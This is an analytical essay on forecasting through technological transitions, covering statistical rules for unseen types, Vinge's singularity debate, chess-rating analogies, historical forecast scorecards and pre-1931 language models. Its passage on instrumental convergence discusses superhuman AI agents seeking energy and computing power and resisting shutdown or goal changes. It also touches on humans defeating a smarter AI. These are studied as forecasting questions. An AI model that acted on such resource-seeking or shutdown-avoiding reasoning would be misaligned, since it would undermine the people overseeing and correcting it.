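Mahtani thinks that people usually have some attitude to a possibility before it occurs to them. You would be mildly surprised to meet a second tenant on your first visit to what looked like shared accommodation, but astonished to meet one in a cosy flat where you had stayed many times. Since the thought had never crossed your mind in either case, she argues that something already in your mind must explain the difference, and that it should also guide how your probabilities change. She leaves aside radically new concepts, but these matter most for a transition. Londoners in 1890 may have had an unconscious opinion about whether steam trams would spread, but it's much less clear that they had one about zoning rules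 for parking.

### Counting types nobody has seen

Statisticians have made more progress on the narrower question of how likely the next observation is to belong to a new type. Suppose a birdwatcher in an unfamiliar wood has seen six crows, three finches and an owl. How likely is the eleventh bird to be something else?

Laplace had a rule for cases where the possible types are known in advance. If there are $t$ types, and $n_j$ of the $N$ observations so far belong to type $j$, the probability that the next one does is $(n_j+1)/(N+t)$. In 1838 the mathematician Augustus De Morgan added a place for types "not yet come out":

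$$P(\text{type } j) = \frac{n_j + 1}{N + t + 1}, \qquad P(\text{new type}) = \frac{1}{N+t+1}$$

De Morgan gave no justification for this, and his $t$ is ambiguous. He took it to be the number of types seen so far, which for the ten birds is 3, so the chance of a new type is 1 in 14. Zabell takes it to be the number known before sampling began. If the birdwatcher arrived with no list at all, $t$ is 0 and the chance is 1 in 11. (Types discovered along the way then have probability $n_j/(N+1)$, without the extra 1 on top.)

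A good reason to prefer Zabell's reading is that, under it, the order of the sightings doesn't affect a pattern's probability. With three birds, the patterns "two alike, then a different one" and "one, then two alike of another type" differ only in order. Their probabilities are 1/6 and 2/15 with De Morgan's growing $t$, but both are 1/6 with $t$ fixed at 0.

Zabell's argument depends on this indifference to order, known as exchangeability. The birdwatcher can't assign a probability to "owl" without the concept of an owl, but they can assign one to "the third bird is of the same type as the first". So they can have beliefs about the *pattern* of repeats and novelties before they know what any of the types will be. Exchangeability then means that two patterns are equally probable if they contain groups of the same sizes. From work by the mathematician John Kingman on such patterns, Zabell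 shows that De Morgan's rule is a special case of a rule that the geneticist Warren Ewens derived in 1972:

$$P(\text{type } j) = \frac{n_j}{N + \theta}, \qquad P(\text{new type}) = \frac{\theta}{N + \theta}$$

An urn starts with a single black ball of weight $\theta$. If you draw a coloured ball, you put it back with another of the same colour, and if you draw the black ball, you put it back with a ball of a new colour. Setting $\theta$ to 1 gives De Morgan's rule for someone who starts with no list.

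Zabell concludes that De Morgan's answer is "far from arbitrary", and describes the family of rules as the standard expression of ignorance about types. But using one of these rules still requires an assumption about how common new types are, which is set by $\theta$. With $\theta = 1$, the chance that the eleventh bird is new is 9 percent. With $\theta = 5$, it is 33 percent. The expected number of types among ten birds is 2.9 when $\theta$ is 1, 4.0 when it is 2 and 5.8 when it is 5, so seeing three types suggests a value close to 1, but ten birds can't rule out 2.

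The Good–Turing estimate comes from codebreaking. According to Zabell, Alan Turing realised during the Second World War that it matters how many types have appeared once, how many twice, and so on. I. J. Good, his statistical assistant, published work on the idea after the war. Write $a_r$ for the number of types seen exactly $r$ times. The estimated chance of a new type is

$$P(\text{new type}) \approx \frac{a_1}{N}$$

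We can see why by removing each of the ten birds from the record in turn and checking whether its type appears among the other nine. Only the owl's type does not, so one bird in ten was new relative to the rest.

For a type seen $r$ times, the full method gives a probability of $\frac{r+1}{N} \cdot \frac{a_{r+1}}{a_r}$. No type in this sample appeared exactly two, four or seven times, so the formula gives the owl, the finches and the crows zero probability. Statisticians smooth the counts to avoid this. With so few birds, the simplest fix is to divide the remaining 0.9 among the observed types in proportion to their sightings.

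| Probability that the eleventh bird is | a crow (6 seen) | a finch (3) | an owl (1) | a new type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Morgan, three types known beforehand | 0.500 | 0.286 | 0.143 | 0.071 |
| De Morgan, no types known beforehand (Ewens with $\theta = 1$) | 0.545 | 0.273 | 0.091 | 0.091 |
| Ewens with $\theta = 2$ | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.083 | 0.167 |
| Good–Turing, seen types rescaled | 0.540 | 0.270 | 0.090 | 0.100 |

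The estimates are close here, but they can differ. Good–Turing would give a 20 percent chance of a new type if the counts had been 8, 1 and 1, and a zero chance if they had been 4, 3 and 3. The Ewens rule gives the same chance in both cases, because it uses only the number of observations. Zero is plainly overconfident after ten birds. With large samples, though, the number of types seen once is very informative. Zabell mentions that statisticians have used methods of this kind to estimate how many words Shakespeare knew.

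A small chance of seeing a new type on each observation adds up over many observations. Under De Morgan's rule with no types known beforehand, the probability after ten birds that the next $m$ include nothing new is $10/(10+m)$. The next ten birds therefore have an even chance of including at least one new type.

These rules also bear on the dispute about reverse Bayesianism. Schipper (2022) proves in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* that De Morgan's rule and the Ewens rule both satisfy it. Under the Ewens rule, for example, crows are twice as likely as finches both before a new type of bird appears (6/11 against 3/11) and after (6/12 against 3/12). A generalisation of the Ewens rule in which each past novelty makes further novelty more likely also satisfies reverse Bayesianism. But exchangeable patterns alone don't guarantee it, and a rule that the philosopher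 Theo Kuipers proposed in 1973 violates it. With one choice of its parameters, crows are 1.75 times as likely as finches after the ten birds, and 1.8 times as likely once a fourth type has turned up.

Good–Turing, which Schipper's theorem doesn't cover, also fails in its full form. A new type adds one to $a_1$, which lowers the estimate for every other type seen once but doesn't change the estimates for types seen three or more times.

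Schipper finds a violation understandable when a discovery changes how a person interprets what they already knew, but points out that sampling doesn't involve such a change. Seeing an unfamiliar bird, for example, doesn't change how an observer interprets earlier sightings of crows and finches. The motor truck, however, could reverse the meaning of past experience, in which railways had increased the demand for horses.

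### Thirty years of horses, then thirty of cars

Suppose horses carry most of a city's traffic for thirty years, and motor vehicles carry most of it for the next thirty. If no types of transport were known beforehand, De Morgan's rule gives horses a 49 percent chance of carrying most of the traffic in the sixty-first year, motor vehicles 49 percent and something new 2 percent. Anyone who lived there would think this absurd. The rule goes wrong because it assumes exchangeability, which means it ignores the order of events, and in a transition most of the information is in that order.

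Schipper suggests applying the models to new ideas and technologies, and says exchangeability may be justified if each round of research follows the same procedure. That could be reasonable for a funding agency over a few years. Over a whole transition, though, discoveries change how people do research and can speed it up. The Ewens rule can't represent this, because the probability it gives to a novelty, $\theta/(N+\theta)$, falls with every observation, however many novelties have just appeared. Under the generalised rule, past novelties slow the decline, but the probability still tends towards zero.

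Counting also requires somebody to decide which things belong to the same type. Birdwatchers can agree that two crows do, but the motor car in 1890 could be classed as a new kind of transport or as another carriage with a different source of power. A forecaster who uses broad categories will count fewer novelties, and so expect fewer, than one who uses narrow categories, even if they agree on the facts.

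A good estimate of the chance of something new would give the forecaster $1-w$, the probability that the model has the wrong parts, but not what would follow if it did. Steele and Stefánsson point out that people sensibly go to film festivals partly to see films by directors they have never heard of. They can do so because they have been to festivals before and know roughly how much they tend to enjoy an unfamiliar film. The other example is a plan to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere, which nobody has tried on the scale required. Steele and Stefánsson think we might still estimate roughly whether it is worth doing, while expecting side effects that we can't yet describe. But without earlier attempts, it is hard to see how we could judge whether those side effects were likely to be mild or disastrous, and the first society to go through a transition is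 in the same position.

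## Predicting minds more capable than the forecaster

In the cases so far, forecasters had to predict what people of roughly their own intelligence would do. Someone in 1890 who heard of a cheap, fast vehicle could ask what they would do with one, and the answer would have been some guide to what other people would do. Vinge's 1993 essay describes a transition that would remove this advantage, because minds more capable than ours would make many of the decisions.

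### Vinge's wall

Vinge based his argument on how fast problems can be solved. Animals adapt to problems mostly at the pace of natural selection, in which each variation is tested on living creatures. People can test a plan in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines could run such tests much faster still, and could design machines more intelligent than themselves. Vinge therefore expected the future to differ from the human past as much as people differ from other animals, and thought that developments people had placed a million years away might come within a century.

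Earlier inventions gave people new tools but left human minds in charge of using and improving them. Vinge thought von Neumann still meant that kind of progress when he talked about a singularity. Without superhuman minds, Vinge expected only a glut of technology that people would never properly absorb.

Vinge also distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind. A "weakly superhuman" mind is like a human one but runs faster. A "strongly superhuman" mind has abilities that a human mind couldn't gain by running faster, just as a thousand years of dog thoughts would probably never add up to a human insight. He complained that most speculation assumed the weak kind, although the strong kind would be a better guide to the world after the singularity.

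Vinge first met the problem as a novelist. In the 1960s he tried to write about the first human with artificially amplified intelligence, and the editor John Campbell's rejection letter began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." By 1993 Vinge believed that science-fiction writers in general felt "an opaque wall across the future". Vinge's failed story is better evidence about fiction than about forecasting, because a novelist has to invent particular thoughts and decisions, and a forecaster can often do without them.

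Vinge himself made several predictions about the singularity and what would follow. He expected it to surprise even the researchers who caused it, and to unfold faster than any earlier technical revolution. Afterwards, he thought, minds would exchange thoughts much faster than speech allows, and parts of one mind could be copied or merged with another. He concluded that our ideas of good and evil would no longer apply, because they assume separate and unchanging minds. But he had only an analogy, the rise of humankind, for what would happen a month or two after the singularity.

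### Goldfish and butterflies

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea. Thirteen did, Vinge replied, and a two-week email discussion followed, as Hanson describes in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. A chapter of the same title by Brin, Broderick and colleagues (2013) presents comments by eight of the contributors.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom objected to making unpredictability part of the definition of the singularity, because superhuman minds might arrive, and change might be very fast, without the result being unpredictable. He also pointed out that unpredictability is a strong claim, since it means no one can know what the world will be like afterwards. Anyone who believed it would have no reason to try to make the transition go well, because they couldn't know what any action would lead to.

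Hanson disputed the comparison between our understanding of posthumans and a goldfish's understanding of us. Goldfish fail to understand people because they seem incapable of abstract thought, whereas people have general language and well-developed sciences of mind. If understanding posthumans required new concepts, he saw little reason to think that nobody could explain those concepts to us. This is a good answer to the claim that we could never understand such minds. But a forecaster has to work out the explanation beforehand, which is much harder than following one.

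Even the animal comparison may allow some prediction. In an email discussion collected in Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), the programmer Hal Finney argued that insects predict people fairly well in the few respects that matter to them. Butterflies avoid large animals, including people who might catch them, and lice and cockroaches have thrived around humans. Finney concluded that we might predict simple aspects of posthuman behaviour without understanding the rest.

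People would have no experience of superhuman minds when such minds first appeared. A butterfly is in a similar position when a farmer ploughs up its meadow. It inherited its caution from ancestors that had lived among large animals for millions of years, and that caution helps it against a child with a net but not against the farmer.

In *Singularity*, a message posted in September 1998, Hanson reported that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable", though he still liked the word. Vinge's revised claim was that superhuman intelligence would produce forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past. He even ranked the possibilities, putting a very rapid takeoff first and no singularity second, the latter because people might never learn to manage complex software. Hanson complained that little remained of the idea except that superhumans would bring big changes.

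Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, took a more extreme view at the time. When asked what life would be like after the singularity, he replied "Mu", a Zen answer that rejects the question.

### Predicting the winner but not the moves

Yudkowsky later developed a more useful position, known as Vingean uncertainty. People who cannot predict what a more capable mind will do may still be able to predict what it will achieve. In the standard example, a chess player cannot predict a stronger opponent's exact moves but can predict that the opponent will probably win.

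Chess players have ratings calculated from their results. If one player's rating is $D$ points above another's, the stronger player's expected score is

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}}$$

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. Equal players each expect 0.5. A lead of 400 points gives $1/1.1$, or about 0.91, and a lead of 800 gives $1/1.01$, or about 0.99.

Suppose a chess player is rated 800 Elo points above the opponent, and a spectator can guess each of that player's moves half the time. If the guesses are independent, the chance of guessing 40 moves in a row is about one in a trillion. Yet the spectator can be at least 98 percent sure that the player will win, because the rating gap implies an expected score of 0.99, with a draw counting as half a win.

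*Vingean uncertainty*, a page on Arbital, a website that Yudkowsky founded, shows that predicting an opponent's moves and predicting who will win are separate forecasts. In its example, you play Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and before each of Deep Blue's turns you write down a probability for every legal move. A second opponent, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random according to your probabilities. In any given position, your forecast of the next move would be the same for both opponents, but you would expect to lose to Deep Blue and have a much better chance against RandomBlue.

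If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, the move is probably stronger than you realized and your prospects are worse than you thought, whereas the same move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder. Your forecast of the result therefore depends on how your opponent selects its moves, which the list of probabilities leaves out. Someone with unlimited computing power wouldn't have this gap, because they could work out where every move led.

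You can't predict Deep Blue's moves any better because, if you always knew where it would move, you could play as well as it does by making those moves yourself. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* limits this argument to games too complicated for perfect play. An ordinary adult can play noughts and crosses perfectly, so no machine could surprise them with a better move. A reader objects in a comment on the page that anyone could predict Deep Blue by working through its program with pen and paper. That is true in principle, but, as with Popper's predictor, the answer would arrive long after the event.

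A chess player's moves are easier to predict when the player is weaker than the forecaster. *Time and Difficulty* (Regan, 2024) describes a model that gives each legal move a probability based on strong chess programs' evaluations of it. Such a model should be most useful when the programs are much stronger than the player. Forecasters would have no stronger program to consult for a mind more capable than anything people have yet built.

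### When ability predicts the outcome

A chess spectator can predict that the stronger player will win only because the spectator knows what the player is trying to do, that the game will stay the same, and how large the difference in ability is. Someone forecasting a technological transition might know none of these things.

A forecast based on chess ratings can be badly wrong if the game changes. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal estimated their own rating at about 1100, against 3549 for the chess program Stockfish 14. The Elo formula gives titotal one chance in 1.3 million. But when Stockfish started without its queen, titotal won nine games out of ten. Without two bishops, Stockfish lost about half its games. Without a rook, it still won nearly all of them, and titotal needed about fifty games to win once.

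The ratings came from games in which both sides started with equal pieces, so they did not indicate that a missing queen would reverse the result. titotal uses this to argue that people with far greater resources might defeat a more intelligent AI, but concedes that the real world also involves secrets, betrayal and new technology, which favour the more intelligent side.

Even the value of a queen depends on the opponent. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes chess bots made for playing with missing pieces. In blitz, a fast form of chess, a person needs to be close to the strength of an international master, the title below grandmaster, just to break even against a bot without its queen. That means a rating of perhaps 2300. By the formula, a player of titotal's strength would score about one point in a thousand games. (Blitz makes human blunders more likely,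 so the comparison with titotal's games is rough.)

Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) offered a prize in a later challenge, in which the engine played at odds such as two missing knights. The prize was for the first person to finish ahead with at least ten wins. The organiser guessed that the winner would need to be rated above 2700, or play at that level in blitz. Someone who had seen only the Stockfish games might reasonably have concluded that an extra queen was enough for almost any competent player to win.

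A forecaster before a transition would also have trouble measuring the difference in ability. Chess ratings come from many games between existing players, and nobody can play against a mind that doesn't exist yet. As titotal notes, the ratings are crude even for existing players when the gap is very large, and directly checking a one-in-1.3-million chance would take millions of games. METR's time horizon is a partial substitute, but only while its testers have tasks hard enough for the newest models.

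Deep Blue's programmers knew its goal because they had chosen it. Bostrom suggested in 1998 that forecasters might predict the first superintelligence's goals by working out which values its creators would give it. If there were only a few plausible sets of values, the world might settle into one of a few corresponding states. He allowed that the creators might accidentally give it values they hadn't intended, and that even if they gave it the values they intended, it might be hard to calculate what arrangement of the world would best satisfy them.

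If several superhuman minds had conflicting goals, the forecaster would need to know how much their abilities differed. If they were evenly matched, the rating formula would give each an expected score of one half against any other, and the forecaster could predict neither their moves nor the winner.

Knowing who will win also leaves much of the outcome unknown. A chess spectator who is sure that White will win has little idea where the pieces will end up. Similarly, a forecaster in 1890 could have known that car makers would get rich without foreseeing car suburbs.

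### Conduct without known goals

A forecaster who doesn't know a superhuman mind's final goals might still be able to predict the means it would use. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro and Bostrom developed this idea, called instrumental convergence. An agent is usually more likely to achieve its goals, whatever they are, if it has more energy, money and computing power, and if nobody switches it off or changes those goals. Agents with very different goals might therefore behave alike in these respects.

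Arbital gives the example of finding a huge alien machine. We might recognise that its cables carry electrical power efficiently, and infer that someone designed it, without knowing what the power is for. Similarly, Bostrom predicted in 1998 that a superintelligence would start colonising space in every direction at a substantial fraction of the speed of light.

A little probability shows why the idea is attractive. Let $R$ be the claim that an agent seeks more resources, and let $G_1, G_2, \dots$ be the goals it might have. Then

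$$P(R) = \sum_i P(G_i)\,P(R \mid G_i).$$

If $P(R \mid G_i)$ is at least 0.9 for every possible goal, then $P(R)$ is at least 0.9, and the forecaster doesn't need to know how likely any of the goals are.

The main objection is that $P(R \mid G_i)$ can be low even though more resources are useful for almost any goal. An agent might already have enough to fully achieve its goal, care only about the next hour, or want to stay within limits that people have set. Seeking power also has drawbacks, including the risk that others will resist. If half the probability belongs to goals for which $P(R \mid G_i)$ is 0.9 and half to goals for which it is 0.1, $P(R)$ is only 0.5, so the forecaster still has to estimate the probabilities of the goals.

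Critics raised versions of this objection early on. When Hanson tried to derive some post-singularity behaviour from first principles, Dan Clemmensen (1998) replied that the paper's assumptions about the structure and motivations of a superintelligence were reasonable but unsupported. The physicist Michael Nielsen observed in his comments on Vinge that Richard Feynman never ran for President, and that very intelligent beings may not want to dominate everyone else.

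Instrumental convergence is most convincing for an agent that plans far ahead and has a goal that more resources would always help it achieve. Even for such an agent, it supports only general predictions. We might use it to predict that the agent would want more energy, but not how it would get that energy or what would happen to everyone else.

### Markets, weather and the limits of foresight

Nick Szabo, a computer scientist Hanson had invited to comment, later questioned whether Vinge had described anything new. He wrote on his blog that if a singularity is a point past which nobody can predict, then the stock market and most aspects of the weather are ongoing singularities.

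One of his readers replied that people know a good deal about both. Nobody can predict next Tuesday's share prices, but investors know roughly how fast prices grow on average over the long run and how often they swing violently. In Hendry and Mizon's terms, much of this uncertainty is intrinsic or comes from rare extremes, and the distribution is roughly known. Vinge was concerned with changes in the distribution itself.

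Szabo's historical examples are harder to answer. He asked how many people in the 1440s could have imagined a society in which most people can read. Unexpected changes this large have happened many times without superhuman minds, as have smaller ones such as the car suburb. Superhuman minds might therefore worsen an old forecasting problem rather than create a new one. Szabo doubted even that, because he expected specialised machines to outcompete any general intelligence.

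Another line of criticism is that a much more intelligent mind might not see much further ahead than we do. *Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020) argues this from chaos, the tendency of some systems to magnify tiny errors. Its simplest example is the rule

$$x_t = x_{t-1}^2 - 1.9$$

starting from $x_0 = 0.5$. If an error in the starting value grows by a factor of about $e^{\lambda}$ at each step, a forecast stays useful for roughly

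$$T = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\Delta}{\delta}$$

steps, where $\delta$ is the initial error and $\Delta$ the largest error the forecaster can accept. Because $T$ depends on the logarithm of $\delta$, measuring ten times more precisely adds only a fixed number of steps. In the paper's test, a starting error of one ten-billionth gave useful forecasts for 49 steps. Making the measurement a million times more precise extended this to 74, or about four extra steps for each tenfold improvement. The paper cites weather researchers who expect local forecasts to remain limited to 15 or 16 days however much data they get.

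The paper finds diminishing returns in chess as well. In tests on 100 mid-game positions, Stockfish was about as likely to choose the best move after examining $2^{23}$ positions as after examining $2^{30}$, which is 128 times as many. But the paper estimates that a player who finds a better move only 5 percent of the time, and never a worse one, would win 60 to 70 percent of games. Slight advantages can add up over many decisions, so modest gains in foresight could still have large effects on the world.

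The paper also defines intelligence by how well an agent predicts and plans, which understates how much people achieve by making prediction unnecessary. For example, a roof keeps out rain whether or not anyone forecast it, and a superhuman mind could presumably build similar protections against many other hazards.

Chaos would still make the effects of a more capable mind harder to forecast. The mind might reliably reach its goal but cause side effects that neither it nor a human forecaster could have foreseen. If the goal depends on a chaotic process, the mind's success also becomes less certain, as in backgammon, where a weak player sometimes beats a strong one because of the dice.

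## How forecasts made from past knowledge have scored

Another way to study forecasting across a transition is to check forecasts that people made decades ago. Few records are good enough to learn from. Those few show how often the forecasts came true, but reveal much less about developments that no forecaster mentioned.

### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, a founding text of professional futurism. It lists one hundred technical innovations they thought very likely before the end of the century. In *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experienced technologists and futurists rate each prediction from 1 to 5. A 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, a 3 meant one that might still come true, and a 5 meant one that made the judge wonder what Kahn and Wiener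 had been thinking.

Muehlhauser (2016) reports in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* that about 45 percent of the forecast innovations counted as accurate, meaning that their average rating was 2 or lower. The judges gave their best ratings to cheap worldwide communication, business use of computers, satellite broadcasts to homes, and lasers. They gave their worst to human hibernation, mining with nuclear explosives, and cheap ground-based missile defence.

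Kahn and Wiener had expected to do much better. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the estimates. Luke Muehlhauser, who studied the record for the funder Open Philanthropy, takes this to mean that they expected at least 90 of the hundred to come true. He cites their second list of 25 "less likely" innovations, which they called even bets, give or take a factor of five. The top of that range is odds of 5 to 1, or about 83 percent, so everything on the first list should have had a higher probability than that.

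The Brier score shows how costly such overconfidence is. For a single forecast it is

$$(f - x)^2$$

where $f$ is the forecaster's probability, and $x$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25. If Kahn and Wiener had given each innovation a probability of 0.9, their average would have been $0.45 \times 0.01 + 0.55 \times 0.81$, or 0.45. They would have done better by calling every innovation an even bet. (They also wrote that the book was not an attempt to predict any particular aspect of the future, so this may be a little harsh.)

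It is harder to say whether 45 percent was a good result for 1967. As Muehlhauser points out, nobody asked other experts at the time to judge the same innovations, so we don't know how obvious the successful ones were.

Albright divided the list into nine fields. The judges rated about 80 percent of the forecasts in computers and communication correct, but no more than half in any other field. Albright attributes good long-term forecasts to sustained trends. As a technology improves, people find more complex uses for it, and as it gets cheaper, more people can learn from it and contribute to it, which keeps the trend going.

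Some of the gap between fields could be luck. If each field had eleven forecast innovations, each with a 45 percent chance of success, the chance of nine or more successes in at least one field would be about one in eight. But Albright's explanation is plausible, and it is encouraging for forecasters. Kahn and Wiener did best in computing, which changed daily life more than most of the other fields did. A steady trend can apparently support correct forecasts even when it leads to very large changes.

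However, the forecasts were quite general. "Pervasive business use of computers" was correct, but it would also have been correct if computers had eliminated most office jobs or created millions of new ones.

### Statements that came true and developments nobody stated

Albright's judges could rate only the innovations on Kahn and Wiener's list, so leaving out the most important innovation of the century would not have changed the score.

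Suppose the forecaster of 1890 makes ten statements about city transport in 1920, and eight come true. The forecaster correctly expects electric trams to replace horse trams, underground railways to grow, streets to get smoother, and so on, but wrongly expects more horses and a denser city. In 1920 somebody lists the main changes in city transport since 1890 and divides 100 points between them according to how much they mattered:

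| Change by 1920 | Points | On the list of 1890? |
|---|---|---|
| Electric trams replace horse trams | 12 | Yes |
| Seven smaller changes | 13 | Yes |
| Private cars | 30 | No |
| Motor trucks and buses | 20 | No |
| Suburbs away from any line | 15 | No |
| Petrol supply, parking and new traffic rules | 10 | No |

There are two ways to score this forecaster:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{statements that came true}}{\text{statements made}} = \frac{8}{10}$$

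$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{points for changes on the list}}{\text{points for all changes}} = \frac{25}{100}$$

The forecaster was right 80 percent of the time but missed three quarters of what mattered. They could raise their accuracy to 90 percent by adding ten safe statements, such as that the river will still flood in spring, without improving their coverage.

Researchers have good reasons to measure accuracy instead. The statements they score already exist, but somebody has to write the list of important changes afterwards and decide how much each one mattered. I made up the points in the table, and another judge might give cars 15 points instead of 30. A judge who has read the forecasts might also remember the changes they mention more easily than the others. Writing the lists before seeing any forecasts would help, but judges would still have to decide whether a vague statement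 such as "there will be new kinds of vehicle" covers the car.

Some important developments would have been missing from earlier lists of predictions. The blog post *Welcome to the Future* gives the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke's list of inventions that people had expected. Some of them now exist, such as cars, submarines and telephones, and others don't, such as immortality and telepathy. The post also describes X-rays, which no one had predicted or even imagined. A judge could score the predictions on the list, but a forecaster would have lost no marks for omitting X-rays.

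The grading of AI 2027, a detailed scenario of AI progress, has the same limitation to the extent that the graders start from the scenario's own claims.

### Political forecasts over 25 years

The best evidence that people can forecast decades ahead comes from politics. In 1988, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked 13 forecasters how likely countries were to test nuclear weapons and declare that they had them within the next 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, he asked 34 forecasters about this and about how likely countries' borders were to change over the same periods. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored the forecasts in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023), after the last 25-year forecasts came due in 2022.

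They compared the forecasters with two simple rules. One always predicts no change. The other gives every country the same probability, equal to the share of cases in which a change actually occurred. Nobody could have known that share in advance, so the second rule has an unfair advantage. The Brier scores at 25 years were:

| | Nuclear weapons | Borders |
|---|---|---|
| Always predict no change | 0.12 | 0.23 |
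| Always predict the actual share | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Forecasters who don't specialise in the subject | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Specialists | 0.05 | 0.15 |

The forecasters beat both rules on both subjects. Specialists in nuclear weapons gave an average 25-year probability of 72 percent to the changes that happened and 9 percent to those that didn't, while the other forecasters gave 52 and 13 percent. Specialist knowledge made no real difference on borders.

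This is a respectable result, especially as the forecasters spent only about a minute on each country, and it shows that some things can be forecast 25 years ahead. But the specialists' advantage is based on few events. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea changed their nuclear status. Pakistan and North Korea appeared in both years' questions, so there were five changes in 42 cases.

Tetlock and colleagues had also deliberately chosen slow-changing variables, which changed in 5 to 25 percent of cases over 25 years. They attribute any success to "posing easy questions in a placid period of history".

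The choice of countries shows how forecasters can score well on questions that leave out a major change. Ukraine and Kazakhstan were on the nuclear list in 1997 but not in 1988, when both were still part of the Soviet Union. It broke up in 1991, leaving Soviet nuclear weapons in both countries and in Belarus. Nobody had asked the 1988 forecasters about this, so failing to expect it did not lower their scores. The border questions began only in 1997, so they did not cover the largest redrawing of borders in decades.

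Averaging the forecasters' probabilities improved accuracy, with the largest gain on 25-year forecasts. Averaging helps because individual errors partly cancel out. It doesn't help with a possibility that nobody considers.

Tetlock and colleagues also tested whether the longer forecasts followed from the shorter ones. If an event has a constant probability $f$ in each period, its probability of happening at least once in $T$ periods is

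$$1 - (1-f)^T$$

A constant yearly risk compounds over time, so a 1 percent chance of nuclear war each year, for example, becomes a 63.4 percent chance over a century. The forecasters' probabilities for 10 and 25 years differed from those given by the compounding formula by an average of 8 percentage points. Staying close to the formula is sensible when the yearly risk is steady, but it could be a mistake before a transition, because the technology may change that risk.

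One severe event could also reverse the ranking of the forecasters. In 1997 the nuclear specialists gave a 5 percent chance of nuclear war within ten years, while the others gave 13 percent. The specialists scored better because there was no war. If there had been one by 2007, they would have scored worse, at 0.85 compared with 0.73 for the others. A good record from a calm period is therefore weak evidence of who will judge a rare upheaval best.

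### Why so few long records are useful

Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for studies that had scored large collections of forecasts at least ten years ahead. His main finding was that it is hard to learn much from them. He also commissioned a new study, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, in which Mullins (2018) set out to verify at least 400 old forecasts, but he found its results difficult to learn from too.

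Many forecasts are too vague to score. In 1964, for example, forecasters expected a central data storage facility "with wide access" to be in use between 1971 and 1991. The decade in which this came true depends on whether "wide access" means thousands, millions or billions of people. Forecasters also rarely gave probabilities, and often had little reason to be accurate because nobody planned to check. Where one method did better than another, the studies' designs seldom make it possible to tell why.

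A precise forecast can still be impossible to check. A 1967 forecast said that about 232 million Americans would be aged 14 or older in 2000. The study Muehlhauser commissioned found two sources for the true figure, but they gave substantially different numbers, and one counted people aged 15 and older. Muehlhauser notes that an agency may stop reliably measuring a variable before the forecast's target date.

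Forecasts are easiest to score when people still measure the variable, such as population or the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air. We can check Jevons's coal table because Britain kept counting its coal. If a transition makes a variable so irrelevant that people stop recording it, forecasts of that variable tend to disappear from the record, although they may have been the worst ones. A collection of scoreable forecasts could therefore make the future look more predictable than it was.

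### Models that have read only old text

Another problem with experiments on people is that participants can't forget what happened after 1930. A vintage language model, which is trained only on old text, might avoid this. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford released one called talkie in April 2026 (*Introducing talkie*). It has 13 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), and its developers trained it on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English text from before 1931.

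*Time Machine Experiments* (2026) warns that telling a modern model to pretend it is 1930, though easier, doesn't reliably remove later knowledge. Knowledge of the Second World War might affect the model's answer even if the answer doesn't mention the war.

Levine and colleagues measured how surprising talkie found nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times*'s "On This Day" feature. A language model reads a text one token at a time and gives a probability to each possible next token. If $p_i$ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and the text is $n$ bytes long (a byte is about one letter), its surprise in bits per byte is

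$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \log_2 p_i$$

A small difference in score means a large difference in probability. If two 100-byte descriptions score 1.2 and 1.4, the second has 20 more bits of surprise in total, so the model gave it about a millionth of the probability it gave the first.

Surprise rose for events after 1930, particularly for those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) reports a similar rise for TypewriterLM, a model with a cutoff in 1913, and for other historical models. It used 2,344 events from between 1700 and 2025, and surprise began to rise around each model's cutoff. (A modern model helped choose the events, so they are biased towards ones that it knows.)

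The rise is evidence that text from before a date contains less information about events after it, but surprise depends on wording as well as on events. In 1930 anyone could have predicted that Americans would elect a president in 1960, but the result might still score as surprising for talkie because the model assigns a low probability to the name Kennedy. New words such as "astronaut" would have the same effect. *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, found the reverse problem in modern models, which can score worse than chance when choosing between long answers because they assign a higher probability to modern phrasing than to authentic old phrasing.

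The plateau is harder to interpret. It might mean that talkie could no longer predict anything specific about events more than thirty or forty years ahead, and was relying on grammar and on things that happen in every decade, such as elections and earthquakes. The plateau doesn't show that 2010 was as easy to forecast in 1930 as 1965 was.

Later text had also leaked into the training data. An earlier, smaller version of talkie had learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal, and the 13-billion-parameter version has learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* explains that such leaks can happen when a library lists the wrong date for a book, or when a book from 1925 has a preface from 1960.

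Leaks make later events less surprising, so they make talkie look like a better forecaster than it is. The known leaks mostly concern the 1930s and 1940s. This might partly explain why surprise rose most in the decades after that, although nobody seems to have tested it.

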